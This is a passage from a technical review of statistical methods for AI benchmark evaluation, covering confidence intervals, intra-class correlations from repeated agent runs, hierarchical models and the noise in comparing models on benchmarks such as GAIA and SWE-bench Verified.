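Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Their Bayesian calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible before the evaluation. After $S$ passes in $n$ tasks, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every success rate, but they found it wider than necessary.

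The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this simulation because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution as its prior, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior in further simulations where most agents were strong or most were weak. The Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as high as the usual interval's.

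### When an agent passes every task

An agent that passes every task has an observed pass rate of 1, so the usual standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/n} = 0$ and the interval has zero width. The same happens if it fails every task. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals on a real 20-task benchmark in which models had to spell strings using 26 tools, one for each letter.

For 20 passes out of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval is 83.9% to 100%, and for 50 out of 50 it is 92.9% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals for 50 out of 50 start at 92.9% and 93.0%, so the choice between the three makes little difference.

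Suppose the agent passes all 50 tasks in each of ten epochs. Putting 500 passes into the Wilson formula would raise the lower end of the interval to 99.2%, but that repeats the pooling error. If the agent always fails a type of task that makes up 5% of the task population, a random benchmark of 50 tasks has a 7.7% chance of containing no tasks of that type. Running the same 50 tasks again doesn't change that chance, so the evaluator should keep $n = 50$ in the formula.

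### Several epochs per task

Zhou and colleagues simulated 99 tasks with five epochs each, the same design as their programming experiment. They drew each task's success probability from a beta distribution fitted to the results of one of three real models. They generated 1,000 datasets for each model and checked each interval against both the population average and the average on the 99 simulated tasks.

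| Interval | Target | ICC 0.59 | ICC 0.76 | ICC 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled runs | Population | 71.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Normal, from task averages | Population | 92.7% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Resampled tasks | Population | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Resampled tasks, then epochs | Population | 94.9% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Fixed-set | Population | 48.4% | 34.7% | 11.7% |
| Fixed-set | These 99 tasks | 94.5% | 93.6% | 91.3% |

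The pooled intervals' coverage falls short by about as much as the design effect predicts. With five epochs, the design effect implies coverage of 71%, 67% and 63% for the three ICCs. When the target is the average on the 99 tasks themselves, the pooled intervals are too wide, so they contained the true value in at least 99.6% of datasets.

The fixed-set interval contained its intended target, the average over the fixed set of tasks, close to 95% of the time except at the highest ICC. At that ICC, only a few tasks have mixed results, and the noise estimate probably depends too heavily on them. The interval misses the population average more often as the ICC rises, but it isn't meant to contain that average.

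The three task-level methods all performed well, with coverage between 92.7% and 95.6%. Resampling both tasks and epochs double-counts some of the run-to-run noise, which widened the intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%. This widening roughly offset the slight narrowness of resampled intervals with 99 tasks.

These results look better than the 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 tasks, mainly because the conditions were easier. The three models had average scores of about 35%, 64% and 81%, whereas Bowyer and colleagues included rates close to 0 and 100%. Even among the three, coverage was lowest for the model that averaged about 81%.

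Bowyer and colleagues also simulated related questions, in families of five that share a success probability, like five epochs of one task. They tested 2, 6, 20 and 60 families, according to an earlier version of the paper. With few families, neither the usual interval nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the families had the right coverage for every number of families, again with priors that matched the simulation. Task-level intervals are therefore well supported at around 100 tasks and moderate scores, and much less so at 20 tasks or fewer.

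### The t quantile and resampling

With few tasks, the standard error is a rough estimate. When it comes out too small by chance, the interval is too narrow. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 tasks, 2.09 for 20 and 2.01 for 50, which makes the intervals 15%, 7% and 3% wider.

The t interval is exact for normally distributed results, but pass/fail results aren't normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues tried it for the difference between two independent systems. Coverage improved, but they dismissed the method as useless because the intervals were more than 100 points wide on the smallest benchmarks. That objection is much weaker at 20 tasks, where the t multiplier makes the interval only 7% wider than a normal interval. A more serious limitation is that the t interval still has zero width when the standard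 error is zero.

The bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the data instead of using a formula. For a 50-task benchmark, the evaluator draws 50 tasks at random with replacement, so some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its epochs. The evaluator averages the scores of the drawn tasks, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

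With few tasks, the bootstrap is usually worse than a normal approximation, even though it assumes no particular distribution. For averages, its intervals are about 18% narrower than the t interval at 10 tasks, 9% at 20 and 3% at 50. If every task has the same result, every resample has the same average, and the interval again has zero width.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many more methods on datasets of 15 to 100 items. Some datasets were drawn from artificial distributions, including deliberately awkward ones, and others were random subsets of large real benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals were nearly always too narrow. The smooth bootstrap variant kept its stated coverage on continuous and rating-scale scores, but became wider than necessary as the number of items grew. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than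 100 items.

When tasks come in families, the evaluator has to resample whole families, so the number of families determines how well the method works. Qiu (2026) measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by drawing small benchmarks from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school mathematics templates, and SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories.

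| Small benchmark | Families | Coverage when resampling families |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GSM-Symbolic problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| 100 GSM-Symbolic problems | 20 templates | 93% |
| 100 GSM-Symbolic problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 SWE-bench tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| 40 SWE-bench tasks | 4 repositories | 82% |
| 40 SWE-bench tasks | 2 repositories | 53% |
| 40 SWE-bench tasks | 1 repository | 0% |

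With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width. Ignoring the repositories worked better in that case, with 83% coverage.

### Intervals for a difference

Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of systems on the same tasks, usually with positively correlated results. With few tasks, the paired version of the usual interval and the bootstrap interval both contained the true difference much less often than their nominal level. The researchers recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results, whose intervals came closer to that level.

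Arawjo tested that model against a simpler alternative, the Bonett–Price interval, which Bowyer and colleagues had not included. It adds one imaginary task that only A passes and one that only B passes. If $b$ real tasks favour B and $a$ favour A, the adjusted shares are

$$\tilde q_B = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde q_A = \frac{a+1}{n+2},$$

and the interval for B's lead is

$$\tilde q_B - \tilde q_A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde q_B + \tilde q_A - (\tilde q_B - \tilde q_A)^2}{n+2}}.$$

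For B's 6-to-3 lead on 50 tasks, the Bonett–Price interval is −6.6 to +18.2 points, slightly wider than the −5.6 to +17.6 from the usual formula. When the systems agree on all 50 tasks, the Bonett–Price interval is ±5.3 points, while the usual interval has zero width.

The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian model and produced fewer false alarms. The Bayesian model also performed worse above about 125 items, probably because Bowyer and colleagues approximate it with 10,000 random draws from the prior, and fewer of those draws fit the results as the amount of data grows.

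Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over many possible pairs of systems, while Arawjo looked at the worst cases. A method that does well on average can still do badly for particular pairs. An evaluator has only one pair and doesn't know whether the method does badly for it, so worst-case coverage is the safer criterion. Arawjo's worst-case estimates are somewhat imprecise, though. With the 300 replicates used for paired intervals, an estimate of coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

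The paired results in both papers cover only single runs. Arawjo's Python package, *evalstats*, has interval methods for repeated runs, but the paper leaves their validation to future work. Until someone tests these methods on small benchmarks, a t interval on the $n$ averaged differences is a reasonable choice for 20 or more tasks, if the systems differ on a fair number of those tasks.

### Where simple standard errors are enough

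Miller recommends the simple standard error for any evaluation with "a large number of questions", and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues object that many specialised benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of tasks. They agree that the simple formula works when its assumptions hold, and deliberately don't give an exact cut-off for the number of tasks.

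With thousands of independent tasks, the two sides agree. Between 100 and a few hundred tasks, the accuracy of the usual interval depends more on the score than on the number of tasks. Miller illustrates the formula with an invented model that scores 83.6% on the 164 questions of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The usual 95% interval runs from 77.9% to 89.3% and the Wilson interval from 77.2% to 88.5%, a difference too small to affect a decision. When the true score is 95%, however, the usual interval contains it only 88% of the time with 100 tasks.

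With 20 to 100 tasks, the usual interval is acceptable for scores near 50%, but Bowyer and colleagues' rule is better in general because the Wilson interval also works for other scores and is just as easy to calculate. With fewer than 15 items, *evalstats* reports no statistics. Arawjo chose that limit partly because false alarms were hardest to control below it without losing power.

For related tasks, these counts refer to families.

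### Hierarchical models and their priors

A hierarchical model estimates the average and the variation between tasks together. A simple version for pass/fail tasks is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's general level, $u_i$ is how much easier or harder task $i$ is for it, and $\sigma$ is the spread between tasks. The evaluator can add similar terms for codebases, models or settings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that a model of this general kind reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas as special cases.

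In this model, the score estimates the average of $p_i$ over tasks, which can be far from the success probability on a typical task. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 3$, the agent passes a typical task 88% of the time, but its average success probability over all tasks in the population is about 72%.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework of this type, developed at the UK AI Security Institute for expensive evaluations with several nested levels. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with resampling whole families. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount or type of data. This stability doesn't show that the model's intervals have good coverage, because a strong prior makes estimates stable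 even when it is wrong.

Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated agent evaluations often vary more than independent pass/fail runs would. Adding a parameter for this extra variation markedly improved their statistical model's fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark.

With few tasks, the prior can strongly affect the estimate. Suppose the evaluator expects an agent to be good and chooses a $\text{Beta}(9, 1)$ prior, which has a mean of 90% and counts as much as ten tasks. If the agent then passes half its tasks, the estimate is 70% after 10 tasks, 57% after 50 and 50.4% after 1,000. The uniform prior counts as much as only two tasks, so Bowyer and colleagues could use it without much risk.

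Priors on the variation between families are harder to choose, because a benchmark with few families contains little evidence about how much families differ. The prior in Bowyer and colleagues' family model puts the correlation within families between 0.25 and 0.95 with 90% probability. That range suits repeated runs of a task, but Qiu measured a median correlation of 0.034 for the repositories of SWE-bench Verified, and the prior gives a value that low a probability of less than one in a billion. With two repositories, the data could do little to correct the prior, and the interval would probably be far too wide. With one repository, the results contain no information about differences between repositories, so the width of the interval depends on what the evaluator assumed.

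Earlier results can replace that assumption. Qiu estimated the correlation from problems or submissions not used for checking, then widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic benchmarks, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was 76% with ten templates.

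The wider intervals accurately reflect the imprecision, but they don't reduce it. In Qiu's data, the score on 100 problems from ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points between draws, against 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. An evaluator with the ten-template benchmark can use earlier results to find out how imprecise the score is, but needs more templates to make it more precise.

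## Repeated-run experiments and the correlations they measured

The running example assumes an ICC of 0.7. Measuring the ICC for a real benchmark requires running the same system on the same tasks several times. Three research teams have done this on a large scale, with coding problems, research questions and software bugs. Most of the ICCs they measured lie between about 0.5 and 0.8, high enough that extra epochs do little to make a single score a more precise estimate for the task population.

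### Five runs of 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues had 16 models from five providers write Python solutions to their 99 LeetCode problems. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 runs. LeetCode's judge tested every program. The temperature was 0.3 for every model that accepts a temperature setting. The pooled figures exclude two models, mainly because the limit on output length had changed partway through the benchmark.

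With the detailed prompt, the median ICC of the other 14 models was 0.74, ranging from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. The minimal prompt gave a similar median of 0.77. These values are high because each model either always passed or always failed about 80% of the problems, so repeated runs can reduce noise only on the rest. Compared with a single epoch, unlimited epochs would narrow the median model's interval by 14%, Gemini 3 Flash's by 23% and Qwen-Turbo's by only 2%. Five epochs achieve most of this narrowing. After five, run-to-run noise made up 6.4% of the variance of the median model's score, so unlimited further runs would narrow its interval by only another 3%.

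The ICC of any one model is less certain than the median. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.44 to 0.71, and several models in the middle of the range have overlapping intervals.

Despite the 15,840 runs, most of the ranking remained uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models in the ranking on the same resampled problems. Twelve of the 15 pairs were unresolved at the 95% level. The three resolved gaps were the largest, at 6.9 to 8.3 points, and every gap of 5.5 points or less was unresolved. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7% but came first in only 57% of the resamples.

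Those comparisons treat the problems as a sample from a wider population. If the conclusions are limited to these 99 problems, the cut-off for significance under the fixed-set formula is about 3 points for most pairs. Nine of the 15 gaps exceed their cut-off, one only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that the experiment was also too small to detect differences of less than about 5 points between the two prompts with 80% power. More epochs would have helped, because one model with two prompts is a close pair, and the difference between their scores is largely noise. For a model with the median within-task variance, noise alone would make the minimum detectable effect about 4 points with five epochs per prompt.

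### What a pilot can estimate

A pilot of two or three runs estimates the ICC to within about 0.1, but it estimates the variance ceiling less precisely. The 95% interval for a typical model's ceiling was 0.54 wide with two runs, 0.39 with three and 0.33 with five. Around the median ceiling of 1.34, a width of 0.54 means that unlimited runs might narrow the score's interval by roughly 3% to 21%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to measure the two variances, since repetition makes the score itself only slightly more precise.

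Zhou and colleagues later looked for signs that runs of the same problem were not independent. Pass rates for the five run labels differed by at most 1.4 points, so no label had an obvious advantage. This check would miss a provider that returned the same stored answer to a problem every time, but that would have produced an ICC close to 1, and only Qwen-Turbo's ICC was near that value.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, had better data for testing independence. They analysed records of a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, answering 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session affected its answers, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. The excess variation was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.0007. This supports assuming independence for ordinary random sampling, but it doesn't rule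 out caching or drift in a commercial service.

Zhou and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to a temperature of 0.3, while studies of repeated sampling commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. A higher temperature would probably lower the ICC. Bay and Yearick found an ICC of 0.40 at a temperature of 0.8, but they also used a different model and different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

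### Sixty-four runs per question

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty. They also tested eight systems on 50 questions from FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The model o4-mini graded the answers, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

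| GAIA questions | System | Score | 95% interval | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 14.0% to 31.4% | 0.56 |
| Level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 52.9% to 71.7% | 0.77 |
| Level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 15.8% to 30.6% | 0.66 |
| Level 2 (86) | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 44.9% to 63.5% | 0.75 |
| Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 1.0% to 12.2% | 0.30 |
| Level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 28.1% to 60.4% | 0.63 |

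The intervals are wide for so many runs. GPT-5 attempted the Level 3 questions 1,664 times in total, and its interval still runs from 28% to 60%. Its between-task variance was 0.160, which with an ICC of 0.629 implies a within-task variance of 0.094. The standard error with one epoch and with 64 is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.160 + 0.094}{26}} = 0.099, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.160 + 0.094/64}{26}} = 0.079.$$

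Multiplying these by 2.06, the t multiplier for 26 questions, gives ±20 points and ±16 points, and the second matches the published interval. The 1,638 extra runs narrowed the interval by four points on each side. Running 15 more Level 3 questions once each would have narrowed it about as much, but the validation set has no more of them.

Mustahsan and colleagues' pooled formula would give this score an interval of only ±2.4 points, nearly seven times too narrow. The formula contradicts the variance decomposition later in their paper, which divides the between-task variance by the number of questions rather than the number of runs.

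The paper also recommends 8 to 16 trials per question for a stable ICC on structured tasks, and at least 32 on complex ones, because its estimates fell as the number of trials increased. Most of that fall is bias from not subtracting the noise. If GPT-5's 64-trial ICCs are correct, this bias alone should produce two-trial estimates of 0.797, 0.774 and 0.687 on Levels 1, 2 and 3. The published two-trial values are 0.797, 0.774 and 0.686. Evaluators who subtract the noise can therefore use far fewer trials.

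### Whether a high ICC means good reliability

Mustahsan and colleagues grade an ICC of 0.75 or more as good reliability and suggest using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy. They consider accuracy gains trustworthy only if the ICC also improves. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) interprets the ICC similarly, calling it the share of variance that is "signal".

The between-task share of the variance helps show which tasks are hard for an agent, but it is also the part of the uncertainty in the agent's average over the task population that repeated runs cannot remove. GPT-5's ICC of 0.77 on Level 1 is graded "good", yet the interval for its average is 19 points wide after 3,392 runs, and unlimited epochs can make it at most 12% narrower than it would be with one epoch. GPT-4o's ICC of 0.30 on Level 3 is graded "poor", but unlimited epochs can narrow its interval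 by 45%.

The GAIA results also show how poorly the ICC measures an agent's consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3, since its ICC is twice as high. But GPT-5's within-task variance was about 0.09 and GPT-4o's about 0.04. From one run of the 26 questions to the next, GPT-5's score would typically move by 5.9 points and GPT-4o's by 4.1. GPT-4o has the lower ICC because it fails nearly every question, which leaves little between-task variance. (A movement of 4.1 points is still large beside a score of 6.6%.)

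The same problem appears on FRAMES, where the paper singles out GPT-5 with search for low stability. It had the highest score, 77%, and the lowest ICC, 0.50, while Qwen3-235B scored 34% with an ICC of 0.62. Their within-task variances, calculated from the scores and ICCs, are almost equal, at 0.088 and 0.086. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an ICC of 0.65, but Gemini's within-task variance is nearly twice as large. An evaluator who cares about consistency should compare within-task variances directly, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside the ICC.

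The word "reliability" is also confusing because an ICC can group runs by model instead of by task. *Business Arena* (2026), in which agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace, reports an ICC of 0.626 for the agents' final net worth over ten runs per model. A high ICC here means that differences between models are large compared with run-to-run noise. By the paper's formula, averaging ten runs raises the reliability of each model's result to 0.94. That is a good reason to repeat runs, but it applies only to comparisons in the one simulated marketplace that all the models shared. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* concludes more generally that reliability belongs to the thing measured, the conditions the evaluator wants to generalise to and the design, "not to a benchmark alone".

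### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. They tested each model in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and their own minimal nano-agent, at its recommended temperature and at zero. The 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, which are complete records of single runs.

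Each configuration's best and worst scores over the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, which was 0.7 to 1.8 points, is a better guide to how far one score is likely to be off.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. The standard deviation was higher at zero in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and lower in none. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change a word, and everything an agent does afterwards depends on the text so far. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the 5th token when the temperature was the recommended one and at the 56th when it was zero, which is still very early in a long run.

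Bjarnason and colleagues trace two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a bug in the web framework Django. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, before one proposed to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" it. The first run searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

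These results show that evaluators cannot assume an agent's within-task variance will approach zero as the temperature does. Zhou and colleagues expect that it will, and they may be right for a single model call with exact arithmetic. Changing the temperature can also alter what the evaluation measures, as Miller warned. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

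### Estimating the ICC from run-to-run deviations

Bjarnason and colleagues don't report ICCs, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Every run uses the same 500 tasks, so the run-to-run variance of the score is $\sigma_w^2/500$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-task variance. Multiplying the squared standard deviation of the score across runs by 500 therefore gives $\sigma_w^2$, and the mean score gives the total variance.

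DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

$$\sigma_w^2 \approx 500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.113, \qquad \rho \approx 1 - \frac{0.113}{0.344 \times 0.656} = 0.50.$$

Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2 averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. This gives a within-task variance of 0.061 and an intra-class correlation of 0.74.

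A standard deviation from only ten scores is very imprecise, so the 95% interval for the ICC runs from zero to 0.76 for DeepSWE-preview and from 0.13 to 0.88 for Devstral-2. Results on individual tasks provide a check. Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks every time and 47.1% never, so 37% had mixed results. For Devstral-2 the mixed share was 27%. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution, these shares correspond to ICCs of about 0.6 and 0.72. Devstral-2's ICC is therefore probably close to its standard-deviation estimate, and DeepSWE-preview's is probably somewhat above its own. Applied to all 12 configurations, the standard-deviation method gives an average ICC of about 0.5.

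### Nine runs for a two-point gain

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to choose the number of runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they find that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

The calculation behind these figures uses only the variation between runs on the same 500 bugs, so it gives the number of runs needed to show that one agent is better on those bugs. Bjarnason and colleagues describe the aim as separating evaluation noise from "genuine algorithmic progress", which most readers would take to include progress on other bugs. A claim about other bugs also has to allow for the difference variance, $\tau^2$.

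The table gives the minimum detectable effect, in percentage points, for comparing two agents on the 500 tasks when both score about 34% and each has an ICC of 0.5.

| Target of the comparison | 9 runs each | 36 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Task population, correlation 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Task population, correlation 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

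If the agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, as those of two versions of one agent might, nine runs bring the minimum detectable effect fairly close to the claimed 2 points. Even then, no number of runs can make a 1-point gain detectable. At a correlation of 0.5, increasing the runs from nine to 36 lowers the minimum detectable effect by only 0.3 points.

### ICCs from other benchmarks

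Several other papers report ICCs or enough detail to derive them. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 public records of coding-agent runs in four combinations of model and scaffold, each covering thousands of tasks. The ICCs were between 0.71 and 0.82. They also tried to predict which attempts would fail. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors were no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts on the same task, so the variation between attempts looks like noise, at least at that stage.

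*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate the parts of a user interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The score was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. On average, the share of tasks that switch is twice the within-task variance, so that variance is 0.087. The total variance is $0.525 \times 0.475 = 0.249$, so the ICC is $1 - 0.087/0.249 = 0.65$.

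The ICC can also be calculated from success rates over several attempts. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent using GPT-4 solved 17.94% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite on an average run, and 23.89% in at least one of two runs. The chance that two runs both succeed is then $2 \times 0.1794 - 0.2389 = 0.120$. Subtracting the square of the average success rate leaves a between-task variance of 0.088, and dividing that by the total variance of 0.147 gives an ICC of 0.60.

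*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents in simulated workspaces, found an ICC of 0.48 in a pilot and therefore calculated its intervals by resampling tasks instead of runs. Bay and Yearick analysed older Llama-3 results on single-call mathematics problems, with 10,000 samples per problem, and found ICCs from 0.41 to 0.61. At those values, 10,000 samples of one problem provide about as much information on the benchmark average as two independent results.

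Aggarwal and colleagues also repeated their five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks with a faster input and output method. With that method, Astra had mixed results on five tasks instead of two, which lowers the estimated ICC from 0.93 to 0.83. The difference is only three tasks, so it may be due to chance.

The table collects the measured values. A tilde marks an ICC derived from published scores or pass counts.

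| Benchmark | System | Tasks | Epochs | ICC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems | 14 models | 99 | 5 | 0.59–0.95 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GAIA, Levels 1 and 2 | GPT-4o with search | 139 | 64 | 0.56, 0.66 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| GAIA, Levels 1 and 2 | GPT-5 with search | 139 | 64 | 0.77, 0.75 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| GAIA, Level 3 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 with search | 26 | 64 | 0.30, 0.63 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
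| FRAMES | 8 systems | 50 | 64 | 0.50–0.74 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 500 | 10 | ~0.50 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral-2, nano-agent | 500 | 10 | ~0.74 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Lite | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 300 | 6 | ~0.60 | *SWE-agent* |
| Public coding-agent records | 4 model and scaffold pairs | 6,306–14,716 | varies | 0.71–0.82 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
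| ComponentBench subset | GPT-5 mini | 278 | 2 | ~0.65 | *ComponentBench* |
| OSWorld subset | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 50 | 5 | ~0.93, ~0.83 | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| ClawsBench pilot | not broken down | n/a | n/a | 0.48 | *ClawsBench* |
| GSM8K and MATH | Llama-3 8B and 70B | n/a | 10,000 | 0.41–0.61 | Bay and Yearick |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 5 × 256 | 0.40 | Bay and Yearick |

### Why each evaluation needs its own ICC

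An evaluator who borrows an ICC from this table could badly misjudge how much repeated runs will help. Running five epochs instead of one cuts the variance of a score by 56% if the ICC is 0.3, but by only 8% if it is 0.9.

The values differ partly because the benchmarks have different mixes of tasks. ICC is higher when tasks are either very easy or very hard than when many are of middling difficulty. Even within GAIA, GPT-4o's ICC is 0.66 on Level 2 and 0.30 on Level 3.

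Run-to-run variation on the same tasks also depends on the model, as the LeetCode results show. In *Bank-World* (2026), two models attempted the same 25 banking tasks eight times each. The Gemini model had mixed results on 19 tasks and the Claude Opus model on 11. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model to expose the variation in its coding benchmark, and 16 of 32 scenarios gave mixed results over five runs. A stronger model would probably pass more of those scenarios every time, so an ICC measured on an older model may not apply to its successor.

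The software around the model also affects how much results vary between runs. Srinivasan and colleagues measured an ICC of 0.77 for Qwen3.5 in the SWE-agent scaffold and 0.71 in OpenHands, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied more between runs in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent for all three models, at both temperatures. Within-task variance also depends on how crashes are treated. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers, so an occasional technical fault adds to that variance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* avoids this by discarding runs that fail because of exhausted credit or a dead sandbox.

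How the evaluator schedules the epochs can bias the ICC estimate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalysed repeated runs published by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent and task length alone set the chance of success. Much of that agreement probably reflects lasting differences between tasks of similar length. But Zhao warns that runs launched together can also agree because they share infrastructure, so he compares runs from different batches. If an outage makes every epoch of a task fail, the results look the same as for a task the agent cannot do, and the ICC rises. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running each epoch of the whole benchmark at a different time.

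## What published benchmark records can distinguish

The ICCs in the previous section describe single scores. To see how well benchmarks separate two systems, Wang gathered task-by-task results for many benchmarks and compared every pair of models, more than 100,000 in all. The analysis first appeared in December 2025, and Wang has since revised it.

### Every pair of models

For each pair, Wang calculates the variance of the paired difference. If the records contain several answers to each question, Wang splits this variance into "prediction noise" and "data noise", which are $\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2$ and $\tau^2$ in the notation used so far. The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, since it is already clear which of those models is better.

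Prediction noise usually contributed more to the standard error than data noise did. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the data component was typically less than half the prediction component. $\rho_D$ was therefore typically below $1/(1+2^2) = 0.2$, so unlimited epochs would cut the standard error of a typical difference by more than half.

For the two SWE-bench Verified training runs described earlier, the data noise was about one sixth of the prediction noise, and averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total noise to about a quarter of its single-answer level. That ratio applies only to runs that started from the same checkpoint. Entries on the public SWE-bench leaderboard have one result per task, which is too few to separate data noise from prediction noise.

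Wang also calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, which has 164 coding questions, for models that score about 50%. The table is in percentage points, and its last column adds the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.80 times the standard error.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | True gap with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 | 15 |
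| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

Doing both lowers the cut-off far more than either does alone, as in the running example.

### A rule of thumb for single runs

Many published comparisons rest on one run of each system. Wang found that the total noise in such comparisons is much the same for most pairs on a benchmark and follows a simple rule:

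$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) \approx \bar p(1-\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the score of either model. The standard error of the difference is therefore about as large as the standard error of one score. This helps readers who have two published scores and no task-level results, because the unpaired formula would give them a standard error about 1.4 times too large.

Applied to benchmarks of different sizes, the rule gives these figures for two systems that score near 50%, in percentage points:

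| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | True gap with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 40 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 22.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

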